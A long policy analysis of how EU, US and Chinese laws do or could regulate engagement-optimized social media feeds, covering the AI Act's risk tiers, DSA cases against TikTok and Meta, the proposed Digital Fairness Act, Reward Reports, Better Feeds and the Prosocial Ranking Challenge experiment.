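| Proposal | Systems it would have listed | Size threshold | Mentions the objective? |
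|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2023 | Social media platforms' recommenders of users' posts | 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |
| Canada, 2023 | Systems that moderate online content or give it prominence | None | No |
| Brazil, 2024 | Automated recommendation and distribution of content | Large scale, with no number | Yes |

Brazil's version came closest to addressing the complaint that feeds are misaligned. It would have distinguished a public library's recommendations from a video app's even if they worked in similar ways. It would also have given companies a reason to redescribe their aims. Facebook, for example, had described its 2018 formula as promoting "meaningful social interactions". A regulator would have needed to see the formula and the tests the company used to choose it.

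Canada's version avoided arguments about motives, but it would have covered a small hobby forum as well as Facebook unless regulators made exceptions. The European version avoided both problems by covering only the largest platforms, but it applied regardless of what their feeds optimized.

### What a list of uses can't distinguish

A feed's use stays the same when engineers change its objective, planning horizon, learning method or number of users. If the danger depends on these properties, a law that assigns risk tiers by use will put safe and dangerous feeds in the same tier.

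The evidence is strongest for the objective, because the feeds in the Bluesky experiment had the same use but showed people different amounts of toxic content. The evidence for planning ahead and learning method comes mainly from simulations, such as the toy news service whose recommenders behaved differently once they had an outer loop. These simulations are a reason to require tests, but they don't yet show that a long-horizon feed belongs in a higher risk class.

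The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a system can pose a small risk to each person and still harm many people. In an invented example, a hiring tool has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly rejecting each of 5,000 applicants, and a feed has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming each of 45 million users. Each applicant faces 1,000 times the risk that each user does, but the tool would harm about 50 people and the feed about 450. Annex III mostly lists systems that help make important decisions about individuals, so it suits the hiring tool much better than the feed. Nannini notes that recommenders' main risks come from their combined effects on society, and that duties designed for decisions about individuals may not suit them.

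Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks the AI Act is not a real example of it, because legislators fixed the risk classes in advance instead of having someone assess each case. They also had little evidence for their choices, which he considers largely the result of political compromise. The duty to look for risks applies only to systems already in the high-risk class, so a company with an unlisted feed has no duty under the Act to find out whether the feed is dangerous.

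Ebers's remedy is for regulators to weigh benefits against risks, which the Act mostly doesn't do. This wouldn't necessarily lead to more rules for feeds, since he complains of too much regulation as well as too little. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported his research. Ebers also argues that a law should regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology, so that it doesn't become outdated. That principle counts against putting feeds in a higher risk class merely because they use reinforcement learning.

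### The case for keeping the list

A major advantage of classifying a system by its intended use is that the use rarely changes, whereas X, for example, keeps changing its ranking weights. If a feed's class depended on its weights, the company might have to reclassify it with every release, and neither users nor regulators could be sure which duties currently applied. The objective may therefore be a better basis for duties within a class than for the class itself. One such duty could be keeping an up-to-date record of what a system optimizes, as the Reward Reports proposal recommends.

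Defenders can also point out that the Commission can add uses to the list without a new law. It can do so only within the eight existing areas, and only for uses at least as risky as those already listed. It could perhaps add feeds' handling of political posts under "democratic processes". An entertainment feed's effects on sleep or self-control don't obviously belong to any of the areas, so covering them would probably take new legislation. Ebers doubts that the Commission can keep the list up to date as the technology changes, and he is uneasy about giving it the power to amend the list.

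New legislation doesn't have to take long. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July, with a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems whose design or training makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the company lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Act therefore already has a rule that depends on how a system works as well as on its stated purpose. A similar rule for feeds would be harder to write, because people can recognize a forbidden image much more easily than they can agree that a feed has led someone to watch too much.

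Critics of broad listing worry that it would cover harmless recommenders. Music services, recipe sites and library catalogues all predict what people will like, and the cost of documentation and testing could drive out small developers while the largest companies carried on. This is a good objection to Canada's version, but a weaker one to Parliament's amendment, which would have covered only social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

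The best argument for leaving feeds off the list is that other laws apply to them. The AI Act leaves in force EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and political advertising, and the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, including their recommenders. But that last duty depends on size. A social network with 40 million monthly users in the EU would fall just short of the threshold, and it could rank its feed purely for time spent while remaining in the AI Act's lowest class.

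## Do platform and consumer laws cover what the tiers leave out?

A social network with 40 million monthly users in the EU must follow EU consumer law and many of the rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), even though the AI Act puts its feed in the lowest class. Defenders of the AI Act can argue that consumer law and the DSA already deal with feeds, and do so better than a risk tier would. Their argument is strongest for very large platforms, because the DSA requires them to look for harm themselves.

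### The case that nothing is missing

The DSA, adopted in 2022, explicitly covers recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 28 requires them to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines on Article 28 suggest adapting recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Micro and small companies are exempt from both articles.

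Very large platforms have further duties:

- **Assessing risks (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching anything likely to affect the risks critically, they must assess how their services could damage public debate, elections, public health, minors or people's mental well-being, among other things. The assessment has to consider the design of the recommender.
- **Reducing them (Article 35).** They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender.
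- **Offering a choice (Article 38).** They must provide at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

Independent auditors check the platforms' compliance every year. The Commission can require a company to explain how its ranking algorithm works, and can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

If the DSA had applied in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its "meaningful social interactions" formula before launching it. Its next assessment should have included what it learned about viral posts in 2019, and regulators could have asked why the weight on reshares was still so high. The company would also have had to defend the weaker "bad for the world" model as an effective response to a known risk. It is unclear whether a fall in visits would have been a good enough excuse.

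According to recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble, AI that is part of a very large platform is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. Regulators should therefore presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This presumption has little effect on entertainment feeds, which have hardly any duties under the AI Act, and a recital only guides interpretation. But the recital supports the view that legislators rejected the high-risk listing to avoid regulating the same feeds twice.

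The DSA also suits feeds better in one way, because its duties depend on a service's effects. It covers risks to public debate, so the experiment in which X's algorithm shifted people's opinions is relevant evidence.

In 2026 the Commission began using these powers against feed design. It issued preliminary findings on TikTok in February, on Facebook and Instagram in July, and on TikTok again in November. In preliminary findings, the Commission sets out its case, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. None of the three had led to a final decision or a fine by early November.

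### Endless scrolling

The European Commission's preliminary finding in February concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought that TikTok's screen-time reminders were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up.

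The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The July finding was similar. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to the mental health of users, including children.

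These cases are mostly about features that make it hard to stop, and a feed without them could still rank posts by predicted engagement. But changing the features might also change which content a company gains from promoting. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish content lengthens visits by keeping users on the platform after they have lost interest. If breaks worked perfectly, users would leave as soon as they lost interest. Users who wanted two items on average would view two on average, however moreish the content was, so the platform would gain nothing by choosing moreish items.

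Breaks won't work perfectly in practice, and the Commission complained that people easily dismiss TikTok's existing ones. Even perfect breaks would leave the company a reason to stretch one useful video into a long series. But an effective rule about scrolling could indirectly affect what the feed is optimized for, by preventing the company from getting some kinds of engagement.

### TikTok's For You feed

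The November finding was about how TikTok's For You feed ranks videos. The more a user interacts with one kind, the more of it the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the danger as endless, repeated exposure to subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it.

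Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the case as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and the first of its kind they knew of anywhere. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips of what someone eats in a day. Officials argued that these can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when a person sees hundreds.

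The Commission's "rabbit hole" complaint is about a feed that stays on one subject. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to test whether YouTube's suggestions became more extreme than people's own choices, and found that they generally didn't. Because that is a different question, their results don't refute the complaint.

The Commission found problems with all of TikTok's tools for breaking up such sequences. Its methods for varying the feed were ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. That last failure matters for the argument that users can train their own feeds. Pressing a button is worth the effort for Shirali's listener because the service saves the answer. If the effect wore off, the listener would have to make that effort again each time.

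The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as how long they watch. This would change the feed's objective, and some evidence supports it. The Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers contained less anger and sadness than the company's. But few people use controls, so TikTok would have to predict most answers, and platforms' predictions are poor. The remedy also fits the Commission's own example badly in one respect, because a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos.

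TikTok could instead keep ranking by watch time and cap repetition, for example by allowing no more than one video in ten about body image. If that worked, it might satisfy the duty to reduce the risk, because the DSA requires effective measures but doesn't prescribe a ranking objective. Facebook similarly demotes pages full of advertisements by adjusting a score that still predicts engagement.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm because they had TikTok's internal documents and data. If the findings stand, they could affect many other services, since other very large platforms have similar feeds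 and the same duties, as Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

### Personalization is not the objective

Several laws let people avoid a personalized feed, or keep such feeds from children. These laws don't regulate engagement itself, because a feed can rank by engagement without using any data about the reader, or use personal data to pursue another goal.

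| | Uses data about the reader | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranks by engagement** | TikTok's For You feed | The country's most-shared posts, in the same order for everyone |
| **Ranks by something else** | Posts the reader would probably call worthwhile | The newest posts first |

The DSA requires an option without profiling (the left column), but the complaint that feeds are misaligned is about ranking by engagement (the top row). A platform could meet the requirement with a list of the most-shared posts. That list might not be much calmer than the usual feed, since popular posts from strangers were the more toxic ones in the Bluesky experiment.

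In 2024, California and New York passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025 while a trade association continued to challenge it. Under either definition, a feed that predicted which posts a teenager would later regret seeing and left them out could count as addictive, while a list of the site's most popular posts would not.

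Article 27's disclosure duty comes closer to the objective, because a platform that ranks by time spent should say so in its terms. But the article requires platforms to disclose only the main parameters and their relative importance, not the weights. When X cut the weight on predicted replies, it could truthfully have described them to users as important both before and after the change.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further on paper. They forbid companies to set up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to review their models regularly. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels a service has given them. Those whose services can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government and submit a self-assessment.

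These rules cover adults, and they apply to the algorithm whatever purpose the company claims for it. They also require recommenders to promote "mainstream" values, so a feed has to serve the state's wishes as well as its users'. The rules don't define addiction, which gives officials wide discretion. The largest fine they set is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though officials can also order a company to suspend updates to its service.

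### An off switch for adults

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges that the directive predates the attention economy. The proposal covers any business that targets EU consumers, whatever its size, including services such as Netflix, whose own catalogue of films and series is outside the DSA's definition of an online platform.

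Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive design, would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee encouraging it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The examples in the text include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using a service many days in a row. Engagement-based ranking is a less obvious fit. A regulator could argue that a feed ranked for time spent foreseeably encourages compulsive use, but a company would answer that ranking is the service itself, not a feature of it.

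Another change might matter more in the long run. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal would make it explicit that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a practice that keeps someone scrolling even if they never buy anything. The Commission estimates that the whole proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The DSA's risk categories don't clearly cover an adult who wastes an hour every evening without becoming ill.

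Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that users would have to turn these features off themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58 percent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features off unless users chose them. People who answer consultations aren't typical, but the figure undercuts the claim that consumers' experience would suffer. Domínguez de Olazábal expects confusing settings like those for cookies, and worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation.

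An off switch would help somewhat, since participants in Allcott and colleagues' study used their phones less once they could set their own limits. But they had chosen to join a study, and most people on commercial platforms don't use the controls.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the whole category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that books and television could also lead to "excessive" use. The objection has some force against the word "addictive", and "excessive" does need a standard. But the proposal is about compulsive use, and people can have trouble stopping without being clinically addicted. The experiments in which people chose to restrict their own use are evidence of that.

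The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Commission's scientific service, came out on the same day as the proposal. It connects addictive design to a business model that rewards companies for holding attention, and describes problematic use as a possible result. It also reviews the evidence on how well different policies work, including its gaps and disagreements. Its cautious language is closer to the research on feeds than ITIF's flat denial or the Commission's statement in February that TikTok's design puts users' brains on "autopilot".

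### Who has to prove what

Most people harmed by a feed would struggle to prove it, because they can't see how the feed ranked posts and don't know what they would have watched otherwise. The laws differ greatly in how much of this someone has to prove.

| Law | What someone has to show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's manipulation ban | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm | A regulator |
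| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | A poor assessment of a risk, or a poor response to it | The Commission |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A feature likely to encourage compulsive use, with no off switch | A regulator |
| California's and New York's laws | A personalized feed shown to a minor without a parent's consent | The state's attorney general |
| American negligence suits | Careless design that helped cause an injury | The injured person |

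The DSA is the most useful of these for risks that researchers don't yet understand well. The Commission can win by showing that TikTok ignored how long minors used the app at night, without proving that the app made any particular teenager ill. This suits harms that are small for each person but large in total, which the AI Act's list of uses handles badly. It also means that neither side of the argument should cite a finding against TikTok as proof that its feed caused the harm.

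American plaintiffs have a harder task because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so they blame the design of the service instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had damaged her mental health. Juries can award money for an injury, but they don't decide how a platform ranks content. TikTok settled before that trial and has since settled a case in Alabama. Commission officials told reporters that the Alabama settlement addresses the recommender less thoroughly than their own case does.

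Companies often hold the best evidence themselves. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had developed changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users, which included him. His death alone can't show what the changes would have done, but comparing the whole control group with other users could come much closer. The DSA gives the Commission the power to ask for that comparison, while a family would have to sue first.

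### Slow cases and fast feeds

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the South African news site IT-Online. It took nearly two years to reach its finding on addictive design and more than two years and eight months to reach the one on the For You feed. TikTok can now examine the files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides.

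In the only comparable case, the Commission issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined it €120 million about 17 months later, in December 2025. That case concerned misleading account badges, a register of advertisements and researchers' access to data, all of which are easier to check than a feed's effect on mental health. At the same pace, a decision on the For You feed would come in April 2028, not counting any appeal, and X changes its ranking weights far more often than every 17 months.

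A slow case can still be effective, because every very large platform would learn from a decision what the Commission expects. But TikTok doesn't have to change anything in the meantime, and by 2028 its feed may work quite differently from the one investigators tested.

The newer proposals are also some way from taking effect. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They would also have to approve the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. Under its main rules, children under 13 could not have social media accounts, and from then until 15 they could have only a limited account controlled by a parent (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety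 requirements into law*). The bill would also ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two proposals are the first EU legislation to use "addictive design" in binding articles.

### The people nobody has to check on

The claim that other laws fill the gap is fairly convincing for minors on very large platforms. The Commission can challenge a feed's objective and has started to do so. The same risk assessments cover adults on those platforms, but most enforcement so far has focused on children and vulnerable people.

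The claim is much weaker for everyone else. Suppose the network with 40 million users trains its feed to maximize time spent over six months. Under the DSA, it must mention this in its terms and protect users who are minors. If the Digital Fairness Act passes, adults will be able to turn off endless scrolling. Consumer law protects the network's customers, but not people who never open the app and still live with the politics it encourages. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires the company to find out whether the feed is making its adult users angrier, changing their tastes or wasting their evenings.

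## Rules aimed at what a system optimizes

A law could require the network with 40 million users to write down what its feed optimizes, test how that affects people and publish the results. It could go further and require the company to optimize something else. Either rule would be based on the feed's objective, whereas the AI Act's rules are based on its use and the DSA's mostly on its effects. To write either, a regulator would need to know which engineering decisions make up an objective.

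### Four decisions that engineers make

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how engineers set up the task. It describes four design choices and pairs each with a risk, often using self-driving cars as examples.

- **The horizon** is how far ahead the system plans. A car that plans only a moment ahead may slam on the brakes at every stop sign, while one that plans miles ahead may crawl along to save fuel and enrage other drivers. The paired risk is "inappropriate flow", in which a longer horizon draws in information from parts of life that used to be separate. A feed with a long horizon might learn to spot users who are about to log off and intervene to keep them.
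- **The reward** is what counts as success. The risk is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way nobody wanted. A robot rewarded for getting closer to the far side of a maze might walk around the maze. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main risk for social media, where a system could raise engagement by making people compulsive users.
- **The information** is what the system can observe and do. Engineers leave some out to make learning easier. If a fleet of cars ignored pedestrians' gestures, a city might end up redesigning its streets to suit the cars' sensors. Gilbert and colleagues call this "regulatory capture", a term that usually describes an agency serving the industry it regulates.
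- **Multiple learners** react to one another, so a measure can stop working before anyone notices. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms responding to one another briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss. Gilbert and colleagues connect this risk with Goodhart's law. On a social network, creators also learn, and they change what they post when the ranking changes.

X's published weights show part of the second choice and very little about the other three. A rule that covered only weights would therefore not apply to a change from myopic to long-horizon training.

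A rule that covered only reinforcement learning would also miss a lot of optimization. Engineers who repeatedly test new rankings and keep the best act as an outer loop, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, so the measures managers use to choose between versions are also part of the objective.

The four pairings are a useful checklist, but they don't show how often problems occur. Gilbert and colleagues call the risks "not speculative" and cite press investigations that described YouTube as radicalizing its viewers. Later tests with bots by Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not support this, at least for the algorithm YouTube has used since 2019.

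### A record that changes with the system

Documentation for an AI model usually describes it at the time of release, but a feed keeps changing afterward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes Reward Reports, six-section documents that record what a system optimizes and that the company keeps revising. The last column of the table contains a hypothetical report on Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions".

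| Section | What the company records | Facebook's report might have included |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when | The News Feed team, 2018 |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures of success, other measures to watch, and ways the system could fail | More conversation between friends; might promote quarrels |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can object | Users, publishers, and people who never open the app |
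| Implementation | The reward, the data and known limitations | A reshare counts 30 times as much as a like |
| Evaluation | Tests, and the standard for passing them | Surveys on whether people valued the posts |
| Maintenance | What would trigger an update, and a log of changes | 2019: staff link viral posts to misinformation. 2020: company cuts the reshare weight to 1.5 |

The last section matters most for assigning blame, because a dated log would show how long a company kept a formula after learning that it did harm. Korinek and Balwit describe two versions of Mark, one dismayed by what his system did and one content to carry on. The two would leave different logs even if they ran identical software.

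Gilbert and colleagues want trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to use these reports, and courts to be able to rely on them. In the EU, a report could form part of the risk assessment that very large platforms must already carry out under the DSA. Regulators could also require the report to include a forecast, made with a method like Carroll and colleagues', of how a new recommender would shift users' preferences.

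Facebook is also a hard case for the proposal. Its feed had hundreds of parameters, and engineers updated them several times a day. A former employee said the system had grown so complex that data scientists couldn't trace its bad effects to the 2018 change. A company can't document a cause it hasn't found, and a report on every small adjustment would be unreadable. Gilbert and colleagues also don't test whether writing such a report changes what a company does.

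### What *Better Feeds* would require

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), whose 16 authors include Narayanan, Moehring and former platform employees, is more specific about what a law should say. *Better Feeds* rejects the assumption in many laws that the choice is between today's feeds and chronological or unpersonalized ones. Chronological feeds reward people who post constantly, and they can contain more junk. In Meta's 2020 experiments, switching people to chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram.

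The authors instead want recommenders to serve "long-term value", meaning what users want when they think deliberately about the future. They propose three groups of duties for the United States:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the recommenders.
- **Choices and defaults.** Platforms would offer at least one recommender optimized for long-term value and respect users' stated wishes about what to show or block. Minors would get that recommender by default, or an unpersonalized one if the platform didn't know enough about what benefits them.
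- **Long tests.** Platforms would keep a "holdout" group on an unchanged version of the product for at least 12 months, starting a new group each year. They would publish how the group compared with other users, and an independent auditor would check the results.

The duty to disclose team metrics is perhaps the most revealing of these. A formula can contain hundreds of terms, but if a team's bonuses depend on how much time users spend on the feed, its engineers will probably adjust those terms to increase it.

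The rule on weights is weaker because platforms would report only the quartile each weight falls into, to protect trade secrets. When X cut its reply weight, for example, the reported quartile might not have changed. Quartiles of the raw weights would also exaggerate the importance of rare actions such as copying a link, which need large weights to have any effect.

Long holdouts would catch slow effects that a two-week test misses. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with bedtime reminders, the platform boosted at most one reminder video per viewer, and only about 18 percent of the treated group received one. But the recommender learned enough from those viewers' reactions to keep use higher for weeks. The experiment also shows why adding wholesome videos may achieve little if the system still optimizes engagement.

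But a holdout only shows whether a year's changes made the product better or worse. If the feed was already bad for people when the year began, both groups would have a bad feed. A holdout would also miss harm to society at large, as shorter tests do.

Giving adults a choice may not help many of them either. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 percent of people hid "like" counts when they had to turn that setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. For countries outside the United States, *Better Feeds* recommends making long-term value the default for everyone.

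### What platforms know about other signals

Platforms already use signals other than engagement, so such rules wouldn't depend on untried technology. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence on several of these signals at their workshop with platform staff, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

Predicted survey answers can improve political feeds. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Negative signals can help too. Facebook trained a model on taps of the X that hides a post, and using its predictions in ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent.

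Another signal is who engages with a post. "Bridging-based ranking" favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. X uses a similar principle to choose Community Notes, the corrections users write for one another's posts. In 2023 the video site Dailymotion announced a recommender that mixes in videos with a different opinion, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

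In an interview, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), two members of the workshop team explain why companies don't do more of this. Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, blames impatience, because the benefits of quality signals may take two years to appear. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at CHAI, adds that companies don't share their findings, so smaller platforms may not know that quality can pay. If ignorance is the main problem, publishing results could help a lot. *Better Feeds*, which both men helped to write, instead attributes the problem mainly to the gap between companies' incentives and users' interests. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model even though it knew what the stronger version would do, which supports that explanation.

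Changing the ranking seldom has a measurable effect on people's lives in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between people with the new ranking formula and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Narrower goals are easier to reach. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to make people happier. A rule that names a specific harm would therefore be easier to test than one that requires companies to improve well-being.

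### Five other ways to rank, tested for six months

None of this showed whether a different objective would help outside a company's own tests. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (March 2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues reported what they call the first direct comparison of several alternative algorithms on several real platforms. They chose three rankers through a peer-reviewed competition and added two of their own, which used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also partly funded the work.

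| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
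| Add News | Inserted stories on subjects the user liked from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of these rankers or to a control group. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election. A browser extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts a platform sent, and the researchers' server reordered, removed or added posts before the participant saw them.

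Averaged over the five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In recent decades, that gap has taken about two and a half years to grow by the same amount in the United States.

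Some of the change came from people cooling toward their own side, so their warmth toward the other side rose by less than 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues measured a rise of 2.1 degrees after one week of fewer hostile posts. The two studies used different rankers, but comparing them provides no evidence that such effects keep growing over six months.

People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues don't know why the platforms differed. The result for X is good evidence that a platform's own ranking doesn't always maximize the time people spend there. But the description in the paper's subtitle, less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", is an overstatement. If, hypothetically, people used Facebook on their computers for 30 minutes a day, a loss of 0.37 minutes would be 1.2 percent, more than three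 times the gain in time that Kuaishou thought worth publishing.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, caused most of the decline. Both replaced some political posts with ones from accounts that people didn't follow, and may have removed posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team admits in a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it didn't really test the rankers on users beforehand. Well-being didn't detectably change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

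The experiment had several limits:

- **It covered only desktop browsers.** Most people use social media mainly on phones, where participants still saw the ordinary feeds. This probably made the effects smaller. It also means that somebody annoyed by the new feed could switch to a phone without the researchers noticing.
- **The main results pool all five rankers.** Only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization significantly on their own, by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. The study was too small to show that they were better than the other three, so it can't tell a lawmaker which to require.
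- **It left out people who soon removed the extension.** Of 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis includes only those who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between people who dropped out and people who stayed, but those who most disliked the new feeds may have left early. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 percent, but the chance of three or more would be only about 1 percent. The three findings are therefore unlikely to all be false alarms, although any one of them could be.

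### Would a new target be any better?

Surveys, quality scores and bridging are all proxies, and companies could game them too. Slight changes in wording affect survey answers. For example, people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the phrase "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company could also look for a question on which its current feed scores well.

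*Better Feeds* leaves the choice of metric to the platforms and suggests that public authorities check the results with their own surveys of users. Regulators in Britain and Australia already run such surveys, which don't require any data from the companies. As another safeguard, Reward Reports list measures to watch separately from the measures of success. A company whose feed ranks by survey answers, for instance, could track late-night use without optimizing it, and treat a gap between the two as a warning.

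These safeguards would help, but "long-term value" is still vague. *Better Feeds* says that long-term value needs evidence of what users explicitly want, but it also lists daily use as one way platforms might measure it. A law that let companies use retention as their only measure would allow the moreish feed in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Surveys have a deeper problem if feeds change people, because a company that had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist could truthfully report that he was satisfied.

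### Who decides what a better feed is

A government that sets a feed's objective influences what people read, and China's requirement to promote "mainstream" values shows the danger. Even the Challenge's rankers would be harder to accept if the law required them, because few people would want officials to replace political posts during an election campaign, however well-meant the replacements.

Iyer answers the charge of social engineering by saying "Not making a choice is still a choice." Ranking political content by engagement also shapes debate, and publishers told Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks today's feeds are neutral, but it doesn't show that the government should choose instead.

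American courts have been sceptical of such laws on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a judge blocked Arkansas's ban on designs and algorithms that companies know can cause harm. In February 2026 another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026).

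In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". A California judge then distinguished ranking that expresses a point of view from ranking that only maximizes time spent, and let the state's limits on feeds for minors take effect. If other courts agree, feeds that only maximize time spent, the kind critics dislike most, would have the weakest claim to be speech. A state might then be able to restrict engagement-based ranking but not require bridging instead, because a preference for bridging is more clearly a point of view.

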